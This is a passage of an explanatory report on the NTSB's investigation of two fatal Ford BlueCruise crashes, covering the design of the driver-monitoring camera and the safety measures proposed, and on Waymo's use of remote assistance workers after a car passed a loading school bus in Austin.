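A camera that tracks the driver's eyes lets a manufacturer offer Level 2 automation that drivers can use without touching the wheel. Ford has sold such a system, BlueCruise, since 2021. In February and March 2024, two Mustang Mach-E electric cars using it hit stationary vehicles at more than 70 mph (113 km/h), killing three people in total. Neither driver braked or steered away. In both cars, the monitoring software had classed the driver as attentive throughout the last five seconds before the crash.

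The NTSB's *Fatal Crashes Between Vehicles Operating in Hands-Free Partial Automation Mode* (2026) reconstructs both crashes, largely from data that Ford helped investigators extract from the cars.

### What BlueCruise leaves to the driver

BlueCruise combines adaptive cruise control with steering that keeps the car in the centre of its lane. On most roads with clear markings, drivers must keep their hands on the wheel. On certain motorways mapped in detail for Ford, they may let go at speeds up to 80 mph (129 km/h). The car restricts hands-free driving to these roads, whereas Tesla relied on drivers to use Autosteer only on motorways.

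The driver has to handle anything the car misses, which on a fast road includes stopped vehicles. Above 65 mph (105 km/h), the cruise control doesn't slow down for a vehicle that its sensors have never detected moving, though NHTSA's *Collisions Involving Ford BlueCruise* (2025) gives the threshold as 62 mph (100 km/h). Ford chose this design because sensors can mistake a distant bridge or sign for a stopped car, and sudden needless braking endangers the traffic behind. Like Uber's one-second delay, the design leaves a person to handle more of the real hazards.

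The owner's manual warns that the cruise control is not a collision-avoidance system, but it doesn't mention the cut-off. A driver whose car has slowed smoothly for hundreds of traffic queues has little reason to expect that it won't slow for a car that has already stopped. NHTSA reviewed 2,004 reports of non-crash incidents in Fords with partial automation. It found a pattern of owners reporting that the cruise control had unexpectedly failed to respond to a stopped or slow vehicle, and that they or the emergency braking had to intervene.

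### When the camera gives a warning

The camera sits on the steering column and tracks the driver's head and eyes. Software assigns each look to a zone, such as the windscreen, the central screen or the footwell, and counts only looks at the windscreen as attentive.

When the driver has looked away for five seconds without a break, the car displays a message behind the steering wheel and sounds a chime. If the driver is already looking at the instruments, the chime comes three seconds later. A driver who still doesn't look up gets a continuous sound and an alert they can feel, and then the car brakes to walking pace or a stop.

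The five-second timer restarts whenever the camera detects a look at the windscreen, even one lasting only 0.2 seconds. A driver who repeatedly looked away for 4.8 seconds and back for 0.2 could therefore spend 96% of a journey not watching the road without receiving a warning. Few people would drive like that for long, but the example shows a weakness in the rule, which limits the length of each look away but doesn't ensure that the driver has time to take in the road before the next one.

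The system isn't designed to detect drowsiness or drunkenness. Ford's separate drowsiness feature relies on variations in the driver's steering, so it can't work while the car is steering.

### San Antonio: one second on the road

At 9:48 p.m. on 24 February 2024, a Mach-E was travelling at 74.7 mph (120 km/h) in the middle lane of Interstate 10 in San Antonio, Texas. A Honda CR-V was stopped in the same lane, for reasons investigators could not determine. The Honda's driver, who died, had a blood alcohol level about four times the Texas legal limit for driving. The Ford's driver was following directions on the central screen to a charging station.

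At that speed a car travels 33.4 metres per second, or about 167 metres in five seconds. The monitoring system recorded where the driver looked over that distance.

| Looking at | Time | Distance covered |
|---|---|---|
| Central screen | 1.4 s | 47 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.6 s | 53 m |
| Road | 0.4 s | 13 m |
| Central screen | 1.0 s | 33 m |
| Road | 0.2 s | 7 m |

He spent a total of four seconds looking at a map on the screen and one second looking at the road. The car gave no warning because each look at the road reset the timer. Each look at the screen was shorter than two seconds, the longest glance that NHTSA recommends in its guidelines for in-car devices.

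The driver's glances at the road were probably too short to help. The NTSB cites laboratory work in which people spotted hazards in video clips lasting less than half a second, but half of those clips contained a hazard. When only 1% of clips did, viewers missed sudden, obvious hazards 57% of the time. A driver on a quiet motorway at night has even less reason to expect one. The Ford driver also had to recognise that the Honda wasn't moving, mainly from how quickly it grew in his view, which is hard to judge in 0.4 seconds.

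He could have seen the Honda much earlier. The road was straight and lit, with a clear view for about 400 metres, or 12 seconds at his speed, and a driver ahead of him had changed lanes to avoid it. The monitoring system alerted him 29 seconds and eight seconds before impact, each time after he had looked away for at least five seconds. When the second alert sounded, he was about 270 metres from the Honda, far enough to stop comfortably. He evidently glanced up and went back to the screen. The alert failed to restore his attention, which is consistent with the Autopilot trial's finding of little sign that escalated warnings did so for drivers.

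The driver later told Ford that he had definitely been paying attention to the road. The NTSB attributed the crash to distraction caused by overreliance on the automation. His two long looks away before the final five seconds fit that finding, since a driver steering by hand would have risked drifting out of the lane.

### Philadelphia: alcohol, speed, a phone and overreliance

Eight days later, at 3:16 a.m., another Mach-E hit a Hyundai Elantra that had stopped in the left lane of Interstate 95 in Philadelphia. The Elantra's driver had apparently pulled up behind a broken-down Toyota Prius to help. The crash killed the Elantra's driver, who was getting out, and the Prius's driver, who was standing beside the cars.

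There is strong evidence that the Ford's driver had been drinking. She told police that she had, and from a hospital test taken three and a half hours after the crash, the NTSB estimated that her blood alcohol had been between 0.14 and 0.19 grams per decilitre, about twice Pennsylvania's legal limit of 0.08. A second test found cannabis, but nobody recorded when the sample was taken, so the result is weak evidence of how the drug affected her. Prosecutors charged her with homicide while driving under the influence. In March 2026 Newsday reported that the case was still pending, with no trial date.

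According to the car's records, she was driving at 72.4 mph (117 km/h) through a construction zone with a 45 mph (72 km/h) limit. The shape of the road allowed a view of the Elantra from about 160 metres, which gave her at most five seconds to react. At the speed limit she would have had almost eight. She may have had less than five, because a car ahead of her swerved around the Elantra shortly before the crash. The Ford saved only two seconds of data on the traffic ahead, so investigators couldn't determine how long that car had blocked her view.

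The driver was probably using her phone, but this is unproven. An image from two seconds before impact shows her holding a dark object that looks like a phone. Her phone records list no call or text at that time, but they would not show most app use, and police could not download the phone's contents. The monitoring system recorded her, with high confidence, as looking at the windscreen for the whole five seconds.

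To test how this could have happened, investigators put a stand-in driver in a parked Mach-E. They found that the system could not tell whether a driver was looking at the road or at an object in the same line of sight. The test showed that the driver in the crash could have used a phone without getting a warning, but it did not show that she was using one.

Overreliance on BlueCruise is the hardest factor to establish. The NTSB inferred it from the driver's probable phone use and an alert 26 seconds before impact, but it never interviewed her and couldn't find out how well she knew the system. A drunk driver might use a phone in any car, but BlueCruise made it easier by keeping the car in its lane and maintaining a speed 27 mph over the limit.

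### Ford's thresholds and Euro NCAP's

The European New Car Assessment Programme (Euro NCAP) publishes safety ratings for new cars. Manufacturers can sell a car without meeting its standards, but the car needs an eye-tracking monitor to earn a top rating. The NTSB compared Ford's system with Euro NCAP's protocol.

| | BlueCruise in the 2022 Mach-E | Euro NCAP protocol, October 2025 |
|---|---|---|
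| Continuous look away that triggers a warning | 5 seconds | 3 seconds |
| Repeated short looks away | Ignored | Warning after a total of 10 seconds within 30 |
| Look at the road that resets the count | 0.2 seconds | 2 seconds |
| Phone use | Not detected | Car must detect it in several positions |

In San Antonio, a three-second limit would have triggered the last alert at least two seconds earlier. That might not have helped, because the driver had already looked up in time after one alert but had not noticed the Honda.

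A running total is more relevant to his pattern of glances, because 0.4-second looks at the road would not have reset it. The NTSB calculates that he looked away for 14 to 20 of the last 30 seconds, although most of the look that triggered the first alert must have come before then. Even so, the protocol might not have produced another warning in time. An alert came eight seconds before impact, and if he then looked at the road for two seconds, the count would have restarted and reached five seconds at most by the time he hit the Honda. The detailed record of his gaze begins too late to show whether he did.

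In the Philadelphia crash, stricter time limits would not have helped in the final seconds, because the software classified the driver as watching the road throughout. The car would have needed to recognise the phone.

Under Euro NCAP's rule, a driver could also alternate 2.5 seconds looking at a screen with two seconds looking at the road, and so look away for 56% of the trip, without getting a warning. But a driver is much more likely to notice a stopped car in two seconds than in 0.2 seconds.

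Other designs avoid a fixed reset. In 2009 the Swedish researchers Katja Kircher and Christer Ahlström described an algorithm called AttenD that treats attention as a two-second reserve. The reserve drains while the driver looks away. When the driver looks back at the road, it refills at the same rate after a 0.1-second lag. If the reserve runs out, the car warns the driver.

If the San Antonio driver had a full reserve five seconds before impact, his first look at the screen would have reduced it to 0.6 seconds, and his first look at the road would have raised it to 0.9. His next look at the screen would have emptied it 2.3 seconds and 77 metres before impact. That was too late to stop, but he may have had time to steer into another lane. But the same rule would also warn any driver who glanced at a map twice in quick succession.

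### Useful demand or nuisance?

Lowering a threshold can multiply the number of warnings, because short looks away are far more common than long ones. Suppose, for illustration, that a driver looks away 360 times an hour and that the lengths of these looks are log-normally distributed, with a median of 0.9 seconds and a spread of 0.6. About 0.2% of looks would last more than five seconds and 2.2% more than three. The driver would get less than one warning an hour with a five-second threshold and about eight with a three-second threshold.

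The additional warnings would be accurate and address a real risk, since a car at 75 mph covers 100 metres in three seconds. But the driver would look up at an empty road nearly every time, so the warnings could still become a nuisance.

Some evidence suggests that early prompts work. In test-track experiments for NHTSA, published in 2015, Myra Blanco and colleagues found that Level 2 drivers paid more attention to the road when the car prompted them after two or seven seconds of inattention than when it gave no prompts. But test-track experiments don't show how drivers behave after months of ownership. In the month-long Autopilot trial, drivers learned to do the minimum needed to stop a warning.

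For that reason, the rule for resetting the timer may matter more than the rule for triggering the warning. A driver can reset Ford's timer by looking up for a fifth of a second. Under Euro NCAP's rule, drivers have to watch the road for two seconds to keep the count from building up, which is useful in itself. A stricter reset rule would demand more of drivers who keep returning to a screen and almost nothing extra of those who already watch the road.

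A camera can't detect whether drivers expect to have to act. In an IIHS survey cited by the NTSB, between 12% and 52% of owners, depending on the manufacturer, were comfortable treating their partly automated car as self-driving. The highest figure was for General Motors' Super Cruise, a hands-free system that monitors the driver's eyes. These owners may have trusted the car more because it steered so well, and perhaps partly because they knew a camera would alert them if they looked away.

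The European Union has required distraction warnings in new models since July 2024 and in all new cars since July 2026, even those without automated steering. At more than 50 km/h, the car must warn a driver who has looked down, for example at a phone, for three and a half seconds. At lower speeds, the threshold is six seconds. Drivers can switch the warning off, but it comes back on the next time they start the car.

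There is little published research on how European drivers have reacted. Motorists and car reviewers often complain about the chimes in new cars, but much of their irritation concerns the speed-limit warning, which sounds needlessly when the car misreads a sign. Most of the Subaru owners surveyed in America left a similar monitor on, but they were not subject to the European rule's thresholds. Drivers can switch off the European warning without losing any of the car's other features, whereas a Ford driver who dislikes the camera has to give up BlueCruise, so Ford has more freedom to be strict.

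### Measures that ask nothing of the driver

Automatic emergency braking needs no attention from the driver, but it didn't act in either crash. Ford told investigators that it would not expect current systems to recognise a stationary vehicle at night and at motorway speed with enough confidence to brake. The Philadelphia car's sensors detected the stopped Elantra 0.4 seconds before impact, but with a confidence score of 0, and the car needed a score of 5 to brake.

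Drivers can switch off a Mach-E's emergency braking and still use BlueCruise. The NTSB recommended that Ford prevent this in new vehicles. The change would be worthwhile because it would preserve a safeguard without requiring more attention from drivers. It would not have prevented these two crashes, however, since both drivers had left the braking on.

IIHS already looks for this safeguard in the partial automation ratings it began publishing in March 2024. It also tests how accurately the car tracks the driver's eyes and head, whether it detects a phone-sized object in the driver's hands, and how easily a driver can defeat the monitoring. The NTSB notes that BlueCruise did well compared with rival systems, but IIHS rated 11 of the first 14 systems poor, including BlueCruise.

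Better emergency braking could have made more difference. A federal standard issued in 2024 requires that by September 2029 most new cars be able to avoid hitting a stationary vehicle at up to 62 mph (100 km/h), even in the dark. At up to about 90 mph, they must at least start braking, but the standard doesn't specify how much they must slow down.

In an example based on the San Antonio crash, the NTSB calculated that a car doing 74 mph would hit the obstacle at about 39 mph (63 km/h) if it began braking at the distance needed to stop from 62 mph. According to a study of American rear-end crashes, this lower impact speed would cut the risk of serious or fatal injury from about 76% to less than 1%. A manufacturer's system could brake later than this and still meet the standard, so the benefit above 62 mph isn't guaranteed.

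Limiting the automation's speed would also work without the driver's attention. Ford's Intelligent Adaptive Cruise Control adjusts the car's speed to the posted limit, but drivers can use BlueCruise without it or set it to exceed the limit by up to 20 mph. The Philadelphia car was going faster than that setting allows, so the feature must have been off. Even if Ford had required it, the car could have driven through the construction zone at 65 mph.

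At 45 mph, the Ford would have carried about 61% less energy into the Elantra, even without braking. Its emergency braking would also have been more likely to work, because testing organisations had found that it performed well at lower speeds. The NTSB therefore asked Ford to use tighter tolerances that account for traffic, road complexity and what the system can handle.

Such a limit restrains only the automation, so a driver determined to do 72 mph can press the accelerator or switch BlueCruise off, and a drunk driver steering by hand may be no safer. The limit would be more useful for drivers like the one in San Antonio, who was only 5 mph over the speed limit. If Ford had capped hands-free driving at about 60 mph, the cruise control could have responded to the Honda, provided that the sensors recognised it. Many customers would find that too slow for a 70 mph motorway, and the poor sales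 of Level 3 systems suggest that they won't pay much for automation with a low top speed.

Emergency braking also has a better safety record than partial automation. An IIHS study found that Nissan and BMW cars with partial automation crashed no less often than similar cars with only crash-avoidance features. If automated steering doesn't itself make driving safer, even a perfect eye-tracking camera can only offset a risk that the driver took on for convenience.

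### Ford's reply and the federal inquiries

The NTSB, which can only recommend changes, asked Ford to make the driver monitoring in new vehicles count repeated short glances away from the road, detect when a driver is looking at an object instead of the road, and time its alerts to keep glances short. It asked NHTSA to require the same of every new car with Level 2 automation, and asked the Department of Transportation to issue guidelines that include maximum speeds.

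It also wants these cars to record what the automation and the driver monitoring were doing, and to notify the manufacturer after a serious crash. Ford learned of the San Antonio crash two weeks later from the driver's post on an owners' forum, and of the Philadelphia crash a month later from the investigators. Between July 2021 and December 2025, Ford reported 35 crashes and other incidents involving Level 2 systems to NHTSA, while Tesla reported 2,439. Tesla's cars send crash data automatically, so the gap is weak evidence of which system is safer.

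The NTSB also recommends, as it first did in 2022, that new cars detect drunk drivers and stop or restrict them. Congress had told the Department of Transportation to issue a rule on this by November 2024. NHTSA missed that deadline and planned to finish analysing public comments by November 2026. Such a system would have addressed the best-documented human factor in the Philadelphia crash, and it would require nothing of sober drivers if it worked reliably.

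Ford responded that it would give the recommendations "serious consideration". In a statement to CNN, carried by the Texas television station KVIA, the company also pointed out that the investigation had found "no quality defects or equipment failures in BlueCruise". That is a weak defence against the main criticism, which is of the design. Ford had programmed the timer to reset after 0.2 seconds and the cruise control to ignore stationary vehicles at high speed.

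NHTSA, which can seek a recall, began a preliminary inquiry into BlueCruise in April 2024 and upgraded it to an engineering analysis in January 2025, covering an estimated 129,222 Mach-Es. Besides the two fatal crashes, NHTSA identified two more frontal collisions involving Mach-Es with BlueCruise and two involving other Fords with hands-on lane centring. In June 2025 it asked Ford for more data in *Information Request ID EA25001-01* (2025). By early December 2026 the agency had not announced a recall or closed the case.

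NHTSA has since found a similar pattern with openpilot, driver-assistance software from comma.ai that owners add to their cars, and opened an investigation in September 2026. Lambert (2026), in *NHTSA investigates comma.ai's openpilot over 5 crashes that killed 3*, reports that all five crashes involved stopped vehicles and that they killed three people and injured 11 others.

Drivers are using BlueCruise more, and passed one billion hands-free miles in autumn 2026, according to Dnistran, in *Ford’s BlueCruise Driving Assist System Hits 1 Billion Hands-Free Miles*. About 12 people die per billion miles driven on American roads, and considerably fewer on motorways, so the three deaths in Texas and Pennsylvania don't show that BlueCruise is more dangerous than ordinary driving. Crash reports are too incomplete for the mileage to show that it is safer.

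In December, Ford announced a second generation of BlueCruise for 2027, starting with an electric pickup called the Fathom. Levin reports in *Ford's Next-Generation Hands-Free System Aims To Take On Tesla FSD* that the system will drive from motorway entrance to exit while the driver supervises. Drivers will have fewer reasons to intervene, so the car will depend even more on the camera to keep them watching the road.

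## Asking a remote worker to confirm: a Waymo car and a school bus

A driverless taxi can send questions to a worker in a distant office. On 12 January 2026, an empty Waymo car in Austin, Texas, stopped correctly for a school bus that was picking up children. It then sent a remote worker a question about whether the bus's signals were active. The worker wrongly answered no, and the car drove past the bus.

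American school buses flash red lights and swing out stop signs while children get on or off. On an undivided road like the one in Austin, drivers in both directions must stop and wait until the signals go off. According to the NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report that draws on video, the bus stopped in the right-hand westbound lane shortly before 8 a.m. The Waymo, coming the other way, was the first vehicle to stop.

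Three cars then passed the bus in the lane beside it. The Waymo sent the question "is this a school bus with active signals?", and another car went by on its right before a worker in Novi, Michigan, replied "No". The Waymo drove on while the stop arms were still out, and the car behind it followed. Six vehicles passed the bus in all, and none hit anyone.

The preliminary report does not explain the worker's mistake. The morning was clear, so darkness and bad weather were not to blame. The first three cars drove between the Waymo and the bus, so they may have blocked the camera's view or made it seem that the bus was not loading. The worker may also have misread the question or pressed the wrong button.

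### The earlier incidents and the recall

On 22 September 2025, a Waymo car stopped beside a school bus in Atlanta, then drove around the front of it, close to children who were getting off, and past the stop arm. NHTSA opened an investigation after seeing a news report, according to its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025). Campus Safety's *Waymo Issues Recall After Self-Driving Cars Pass Stopped School Buses* (2026) reports that by early January, Austin's school district knew of 20 incidents since the start of the school year in which Waymo cars had passed stopped school buses.

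In NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the problem to its software. The company had programmed its cars not to hold up buses and other priority vehicles. A software release dated August 2025 changed how the cars predicted other vehicles' movements. As a result, some cars that had stopped for a school bus calculated that they were in its way and drove on. Waymo installed a correction between 5 and 17 November and formally recalled the software of 3,067 cars in December. It knew of 12 citations for the behaviour and no collisions.

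The Austin car passed its bus eight weeks after Waymo had finished installing the correction. This time the car waited, then moved again in response to a remote worker's answer. NHTSA had already asked Waymo on 3 December, in *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), to describe the role of remote workers and the criteria by which either the car or a worker could decide to pass a stopped bus.

Phil Koopman, the Carnegie Mellon engineer who criticised Tesla's recall, writes in *NTSB Investigates Waymo School Bus Incidents* that the school district had asked Waymo to keep its cars off the road while school buses were running, and that Waymo refused. He suggests that Waymo could also have put safety drivers in the cars or used bus-tracking apps to avoid the buses. Waymo would have lost some trips by keeping its cars away from buses, but this would have removed the hazard without requiring anything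 of a remote worker.

### From the car's question to the worker's answer

In February 2026, Senator Edward Markey of Massachusetts asked seven companies how they use remote workers. Most described remote assistance rather than remote driving. Aurora's workers, for example, can only give its driverless lorries information or advice, according to *Aurora Responses to Request for Information* (Interiano, 2026).

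Waymo's reply to Markey describes the process. The car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation in which more context might help, sometimes even if it could confidently proceed without an answer. Software assigns each request to an available worker who has passed a test for that type of question. Workers do not watch the cars for trouble.

The worker then looks at the scene. In a 2024 explainer, Waymo said workers can see live pictures from the car's outside cameras and a three-dimensional model of its surroundings, and can replay recent video. Zoox told Markey that its workers can also see the car's planned next move, which could help them foresee the effect of an answer.

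Depending on the question, a worker may check whether a passenger has left the car, answer yes or no about an object in the road, or suggest a path around an obstacle. A senior team in the United States deals with collisions, the police and towing. Waymo says it has never used remote driving, although this team can prompt a stopped car to move off a fast road at 2 mph (3 km/h). As of February, the team had used that tool only in training.

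While the worker considers the question, the car keeps driving or waiting and tries to resolve the question itself. Waymo reports that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests before a worker replies. When a worker does reply, the answer comes on average "a matter of seconds" after the request, and the worker then returns to the pool. If the connection fails, the car should find a safe place to pull over.

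Asking a remote worker to confirm takes seconds, so it cannot prevent a sudden collision, and Waymo does not use it for that. The car has to brake or steer without help. Eleven days after the Austin incident, a Waymo struck a child who had run out from behind a double-parked car near a school in Santa Monica, California. Waymo said the child had suffered minor injuries, and NHTSA (2026) opened an investigation into the crash.

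### An answer the car could not check

Companies present the car's ability to reject bad advice as a safeguard against a worker's mistake. Waymo's cars can reject a suggested path if it is unsafe. In one Waymo video, a car delays taking a worker's proposed path because a cyclist is about to cross it. May Mobility says its cars must validate every suggestion and can reject, adjust or delay it. Zoox says its cars would not act on guidance that conflicts with reality.

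This safeguard works better for proposed paths than for answers to factual questions. A car can check a proposed path against its sensor data and reject the path if it would hit a cyclist. But a car usually requests help with whether a bus's signals are active because its own software could not determine this with enough confidence, so it has little basis for rejecting the answer. In Austin, the car could presumably still have braked for a child in its path, but it had no independent check on whether it was allowed to pass the bus.

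Waymo's cars sometimes send remote workers questions that the software could answer by itself. Waymo could program the software to compare its own answer with the worker's and keep the car stationary if they disagreed. This would help only when the software had fairly high confidence in its own answer. The NTSB has not reported the Austin software's confidence level before the car sent its question.

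*Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance* (Koopman, 2026) lists what has to go right for remote assistance to work. The car must recognise an unusual situation, reduce the immediate risk and then call for help over a reliable connection. A skilled worker must be available, understand the scene and have the authority to act or to pass the problem to someone who does. The Austin car stopped and reached a worker whose answer could make it move. The process seems to have failed when the worker had to understand the scene.

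A remote worker had made a similar mistake before the one in Austin. In 2024, Brad Templeton reported in Forbes that a Waymo in San Francisco had entered a junction on a red light after a remote worker wrongly told it to go. A moped rider braked and fell, but the Waymo did not hit him. In both cases the car acted on a wrong answer about a signal, though two known cases are too few to establish an error rate.

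### Why 70 workers for 3,000 cars does not measure workload

Waymo disclosed in *Advice, not control* (2026) that about 70 remote assistance workers were on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one worker for every 43 cars. About half were in Arizona and Michigan, and the rest were in two cities in the Philippines.

The ratio sounds alarming if one imagines each worker watching 43 screens, but the workers only answer questions. Their workload depends on how many requests reach them and how long each takes:

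average number of busy workers = requests per hour × seconds per request / 3,600

Waymo's cars were driving more than four million miles a week, or about 23,800 miles an hour on average. The table shows how many of the 70 workers would be busy at three invented request rates if each request took a worker 30 seconds.

| One request reaches a worker every | Requests per hour | Workers busy on average | Share of the 70 |
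|---|---|---|---|
| 100 miles | 240 | 2 | 3% |
| 10 miles | 2,400 | 20 | 28% |
| 3 miles | 7,900 | 66 | 94% |

Depending on the rate of requests, the same staff could spend nearly the whole shift waiting or have barely a pause between questions. At the highest rate, a queue would form whenever requests came slightly faster than usual, and a power cut could increase requests far more. Real workloads are also uneven. People take more taxis in the evening than before dawn, and the 70 staff include the senior team, whose members may be busy with a crash.

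All seven companies refused to tell Senator Edward J. Markey how often their cars request help. *Remote Back Seat Operators* (2026), his office's report on the companies' responses, argued that frequent requests would undermine their claims to have built self-driving cars. May Mobility replied that companies count requests differently, so the figures could be misleading. Waymo called its rate a trade secret and said it was not material to the car's performance, because the car resolves most requests on its own.

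Waymo's point about performance is fair, since a cautious car that sends a needless request and keeps driving is no less capable than one that never sends any. But this supports publishing the number of requests that workers answer instead of the number that cars send. Without either figure, nobody outside the company can calculate whether 70 workers are enough.

A low request rate would not necessarily be a good sign either. Koopman points out in *All Robotaxis Have Remote Drivers* that asking too often costs money and delays trips, while asking too rarely leaves the car to do something dangerous by itself. He warns that counting requests can harm safety if managers press engineers to reduce them. A company could halve its rate by improving the car or by raising its threshold for asking, and the published number would be the same in both cases.

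The February ratio is already out of date. *La NHTSA ouvre une nouvelle enquête sur Waymo* (St-Pierre, 2026) reports that in November NHTSA began examining 2,895 Waymo cars, nearly three-quarters of the company's vehicles. That implies a fleet of about 3,900. Waymo told Markey that requests per mile had fallen as its software improved, so a larger fleet may not need a proportionally larger staff.

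### How much the delay matters

Markey also asked how long messages take to travel between car and worker. Waymo gave median one-way delays of about 150 milliseconds for its American centres and 250 for those in the Philippines. The figures his staff collected are hard to compare because some companies gave only a typical delay and others gave none.

| Company | Typical one-way delay | Worst case |
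|---|---|---|
| May Mobility | 100–140 ms | 500 ms |
| Waymo, American centres | 150 ms (median) | Not given |
| Waymo, Philippine centres | 250 ms (median) | Not given |
| Nuro | 200 ms | Not given |
| Motional | 300 ms to the worker, 80 ms back | Not given |
| Zoox | Not given | 333 ms |
| Aurora and Tesla | Not given | Not given |

Half of all messages take longer than the median, and the median doesn't show how much longer. Missy Cummings, a robotics professor at George Mason University and former Navy fighter pilot, argues in a podcast listed by Brapodd that the median is misleading and that the maximum is what matters. This is a sound objection to using Waymo's figures as proof of safety, because a connection that is fast nearly all the time can still fail at a busy junction with poor mobile coverage.

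The objection is weaker when the car is stopped. At 35 mph (56 km/h), the speed limit in the Austin case, a car travels about four metres in 250 milliseconds. The worker's reading and thinking take much longer than the transmission. Delay matters more if the scene changes while the worker is answering, for example if a bus's red lights come on just after the worker has looked at it.

A remote worker with a local driving licence and a fast connection can still give the wrong answer. Markey's staff suggested that a slow connection or a worker without an American licence might have contributed to the Austin incident, but neither explanation fits well because the worker was in Michigan. Waymo's typical delay is shorter there, and the staff's concern about licences was over workers in the Philippines.

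### When a question reduces errors

Asking a person helps only if the person makes fewer mistakes than the car would on the cases it refers. Suppose, for illustration, that a fleet refers 1,000 cases to remote workers. If the cars decided for themselves, they would get 10% wrong, and the workers get 2% wrong. Referral then cuts the number of errors from 100 to 20. If haste or a poor view raises the workers' error rate to 10%, they also make 100 errors, and the company has paid for the staff and the delay without any gain. In general,

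errors avoided = N × (c − w)

where N is the number of referrals, c is the car's error rate on those cases and w is the workers' error rate on the same cases.

Both rates have to be measured on the cases the car refers to a worker. A car might identify 99.9% of school buses correctly and still do badly on the few it refers, because those are the ones half hidden by a lorry or seen against a low sun. The workers see the same poor views, so a test on clear video would overestimate how much they help.

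The calculation also treats all errors as equal, which hides the danger in the Austin case. Suppose the bus is loading in 900 of the 1,000 cases and not loading in the other 100. A car that always waits when it is unsure would make 100 errors, all of them needless waits. Referring the cases to workers with a 2% error rate would reduce the errors to 20, but 18 of those would send the car past a loading bus.

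A car that is uncertain whether a school bus is loading could wait until the bus drives off. The wait is usually short enough for a taxi company to accept. Waiting needlessly is also risky, because the car blocks the lane and drivers behind may swerve around it. Still, the calculation suggests that a company should demand stronger evidence for "no, it is not loading", which sets the car moving, than for "yes, it is loading".

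One way to do this would be to have a second worker confirm every "no". In the example, the first worker would answer "no" 116 times and be wrong in 18 of them. If the second worker made independent errors at the same rate, fewer than one of the 18 would go uncaught on average. This would add 116 questions and about two more needless waits. The benefit would be smaller if both workers looked at the same blocked view, because they would tend to make the same mistake.

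Remote workers could plausibly rush their answers. Waymo told Markey that it measures them on both correctness and handling time. In the experiment by Lu and colleagues described earlier, people needed seven to 12 seconds to place the surrounding cars accurately in a road scene. A question about one bus is less demanding, but a remote worker hasn't been watching the scene and may have just been helping a car in another city. A target of a few seconds could encourage workers to answer before they have looked properly at the stop arms.

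Waymo takes steps to keep the error rate down. Workers train on recordings of real events, and those who make mistakes immediately lose their certification until they retrain. All workers must requalify every six months. They may not have personal devices on the operations floor. When tired, they can log out for a break, and the software assigns their work to someone else. The example shifts that Waymo gave last nine hours, while Aurora's shifts last 12.

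In 2025 the certification company TÜV SÜD audited Waymo's programme, including its training and daily practice, and found that it followed the industry's guidance on remote assistance. Waymo has not published how often its workers answer wrongly, which an outsider would need to know to judge whether the training works.

### Does the worker have a safety role?

Waymo describes its remote workers as advisers. It told Markey that the onboard system remains "the primary, real-time authority for safe operation". Guidance that a consortium of automated vehicle companies published in 2023 likewise states that remote assistance cannot perform safety-critical functions such as driving.

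In *Human Roles in AVs and Embodied AI Systems*, Koopman sorts the work by what the person has to do, rejecting the choice between "driver" and "assistant" as too simple. A person can perform each role on site or remotely.

| Role | What the person does | Example of remote work |
|---|---|---|
| Operate | Continuously controls at least part of the vehicle's motion | Steering from a distant console |
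| Supervise | Watches throughout and steps in without being asked | Pressing a remote stop button |
| Decide | Answers a specific question or approves a plan on request | Confirming whether a school bus is loading |
| Respond | Deals with a problem that has no set answer | Working out how to free a stuck car |
| Stand by | Stays ready to take on another role | Waiting in a pool for the next request |
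| Maintain | Diagnoses and repairs faults | Judging whether a faulty car can finish its trip |

The remote worker in Austin was making a decision. Koopman argues that a company has no reason to ask for a decision unless it could affect the car's behaviour, so the person who makes it has a duty to take care. He also counts identifying an object or reading a traffic signal as part of driving, even if somebody else steers.

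The Austin incident supports Koopman on this point. Waymo's description is accurate about the car's motion, since the car controlled its own speed and steering throughout. But the car had stopped, and it passed the bus after a remote worker told it that the signals were off. Calling that answer advice implies that the car had another way of knowing whether the signals were on.

The distinction could affect anyone injured by such a car. In *Remote Operators and Their Accountability*, Yoshida describes Koopman's concern that if the worker officially has no safety role, a victim may have to prove that the car's design was defective. That is usually harder and more expensive than proving that a person was careless. But Koopman does not want to shift all the blame to the worker, because he considers it unjust to blame people for mistakes that the design of their job made inevitable. The same objection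 applied to Uber's safety drivers.

According to Axios' *What self-driving cars can learn from military drones* (2026), Cummings sat beside military drone crews in their trailers while studying how to improve remote supervision, and she now sees robotaxi companies repeating many of the military's early mistakes. In Axios' *Future of Mobility*, she warns that communication delays or a stressed remote operator could lead to deaths.

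Drone crews often controlled the aircraft directly, so their trouble with delays is more relevant to remote driving than to answering a yes-or-no question. Her warning about stress applies more readily to such questions, because workers under pressure can misread a picture whether or not they control the vehicle directly. A robotaxi company can measure that pressure from its own logs of requests and response times.

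### The inquiry into Waymo's fix

In November 2026, NHTSA opened an inquiry into whether the December recall had solved the school bus problem. Most of the incidents the agency had identified happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). NHTSA intends to determine what caused them.

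The Austin incident shows why the causes of the later incidents matter. If the car's own decisions caused most of them, Waymo needs better software. If workers' answers caused many of them, it needs to change the questions, what the workers can see, or how the car uses a "no". The recall report attributes the original problem entirely to software and does not mention remote assistance.

St-Pierre reports that Waymo says it has received no school bus citations since March 2026. Later changes may have worked, and the lack of citations is compatible with NHTSA's finding if most of the later incidents happened during the winter. But schools close for much of the summer, and police or school districts can issue a citation only if someone records the violation. Koopman notes that most of the reports came from Austin because its buses carry cameras.

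Koopman roughly estimates that Waymo's cars passed stopped school buses perhaps ten times as often as human drivers do, while Waymo maintained that its cars did better than people. Five human drivers passed the same bus in Austin, so the human standard is not high. Settling the dispute would require knowing how many stopped buses the cars had encountered, a number NHTSA requested from Waymo in its December letter.

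### What Waymo's crash record can show

How often Waymo's cars crash is the best evidence on the arrangement as a whole. By the end of June 2026, the cars had driven 271.3 million miles (437 million km) with nobody at the wheel. Waymo compares their crashes with an estimate for human drivers covering the same distance in the same areas. The counts below are calculated from its published figures.

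| Type of crash | Expected with human drivers | Waymo | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Serious injury or death | 58 | 3 | 95% |
| Airbag deployed in any vehicle | 437 | 80 | 82% |
| Any reported injury | 1,024 | 183 | 82% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 93 | 7 | 93% |

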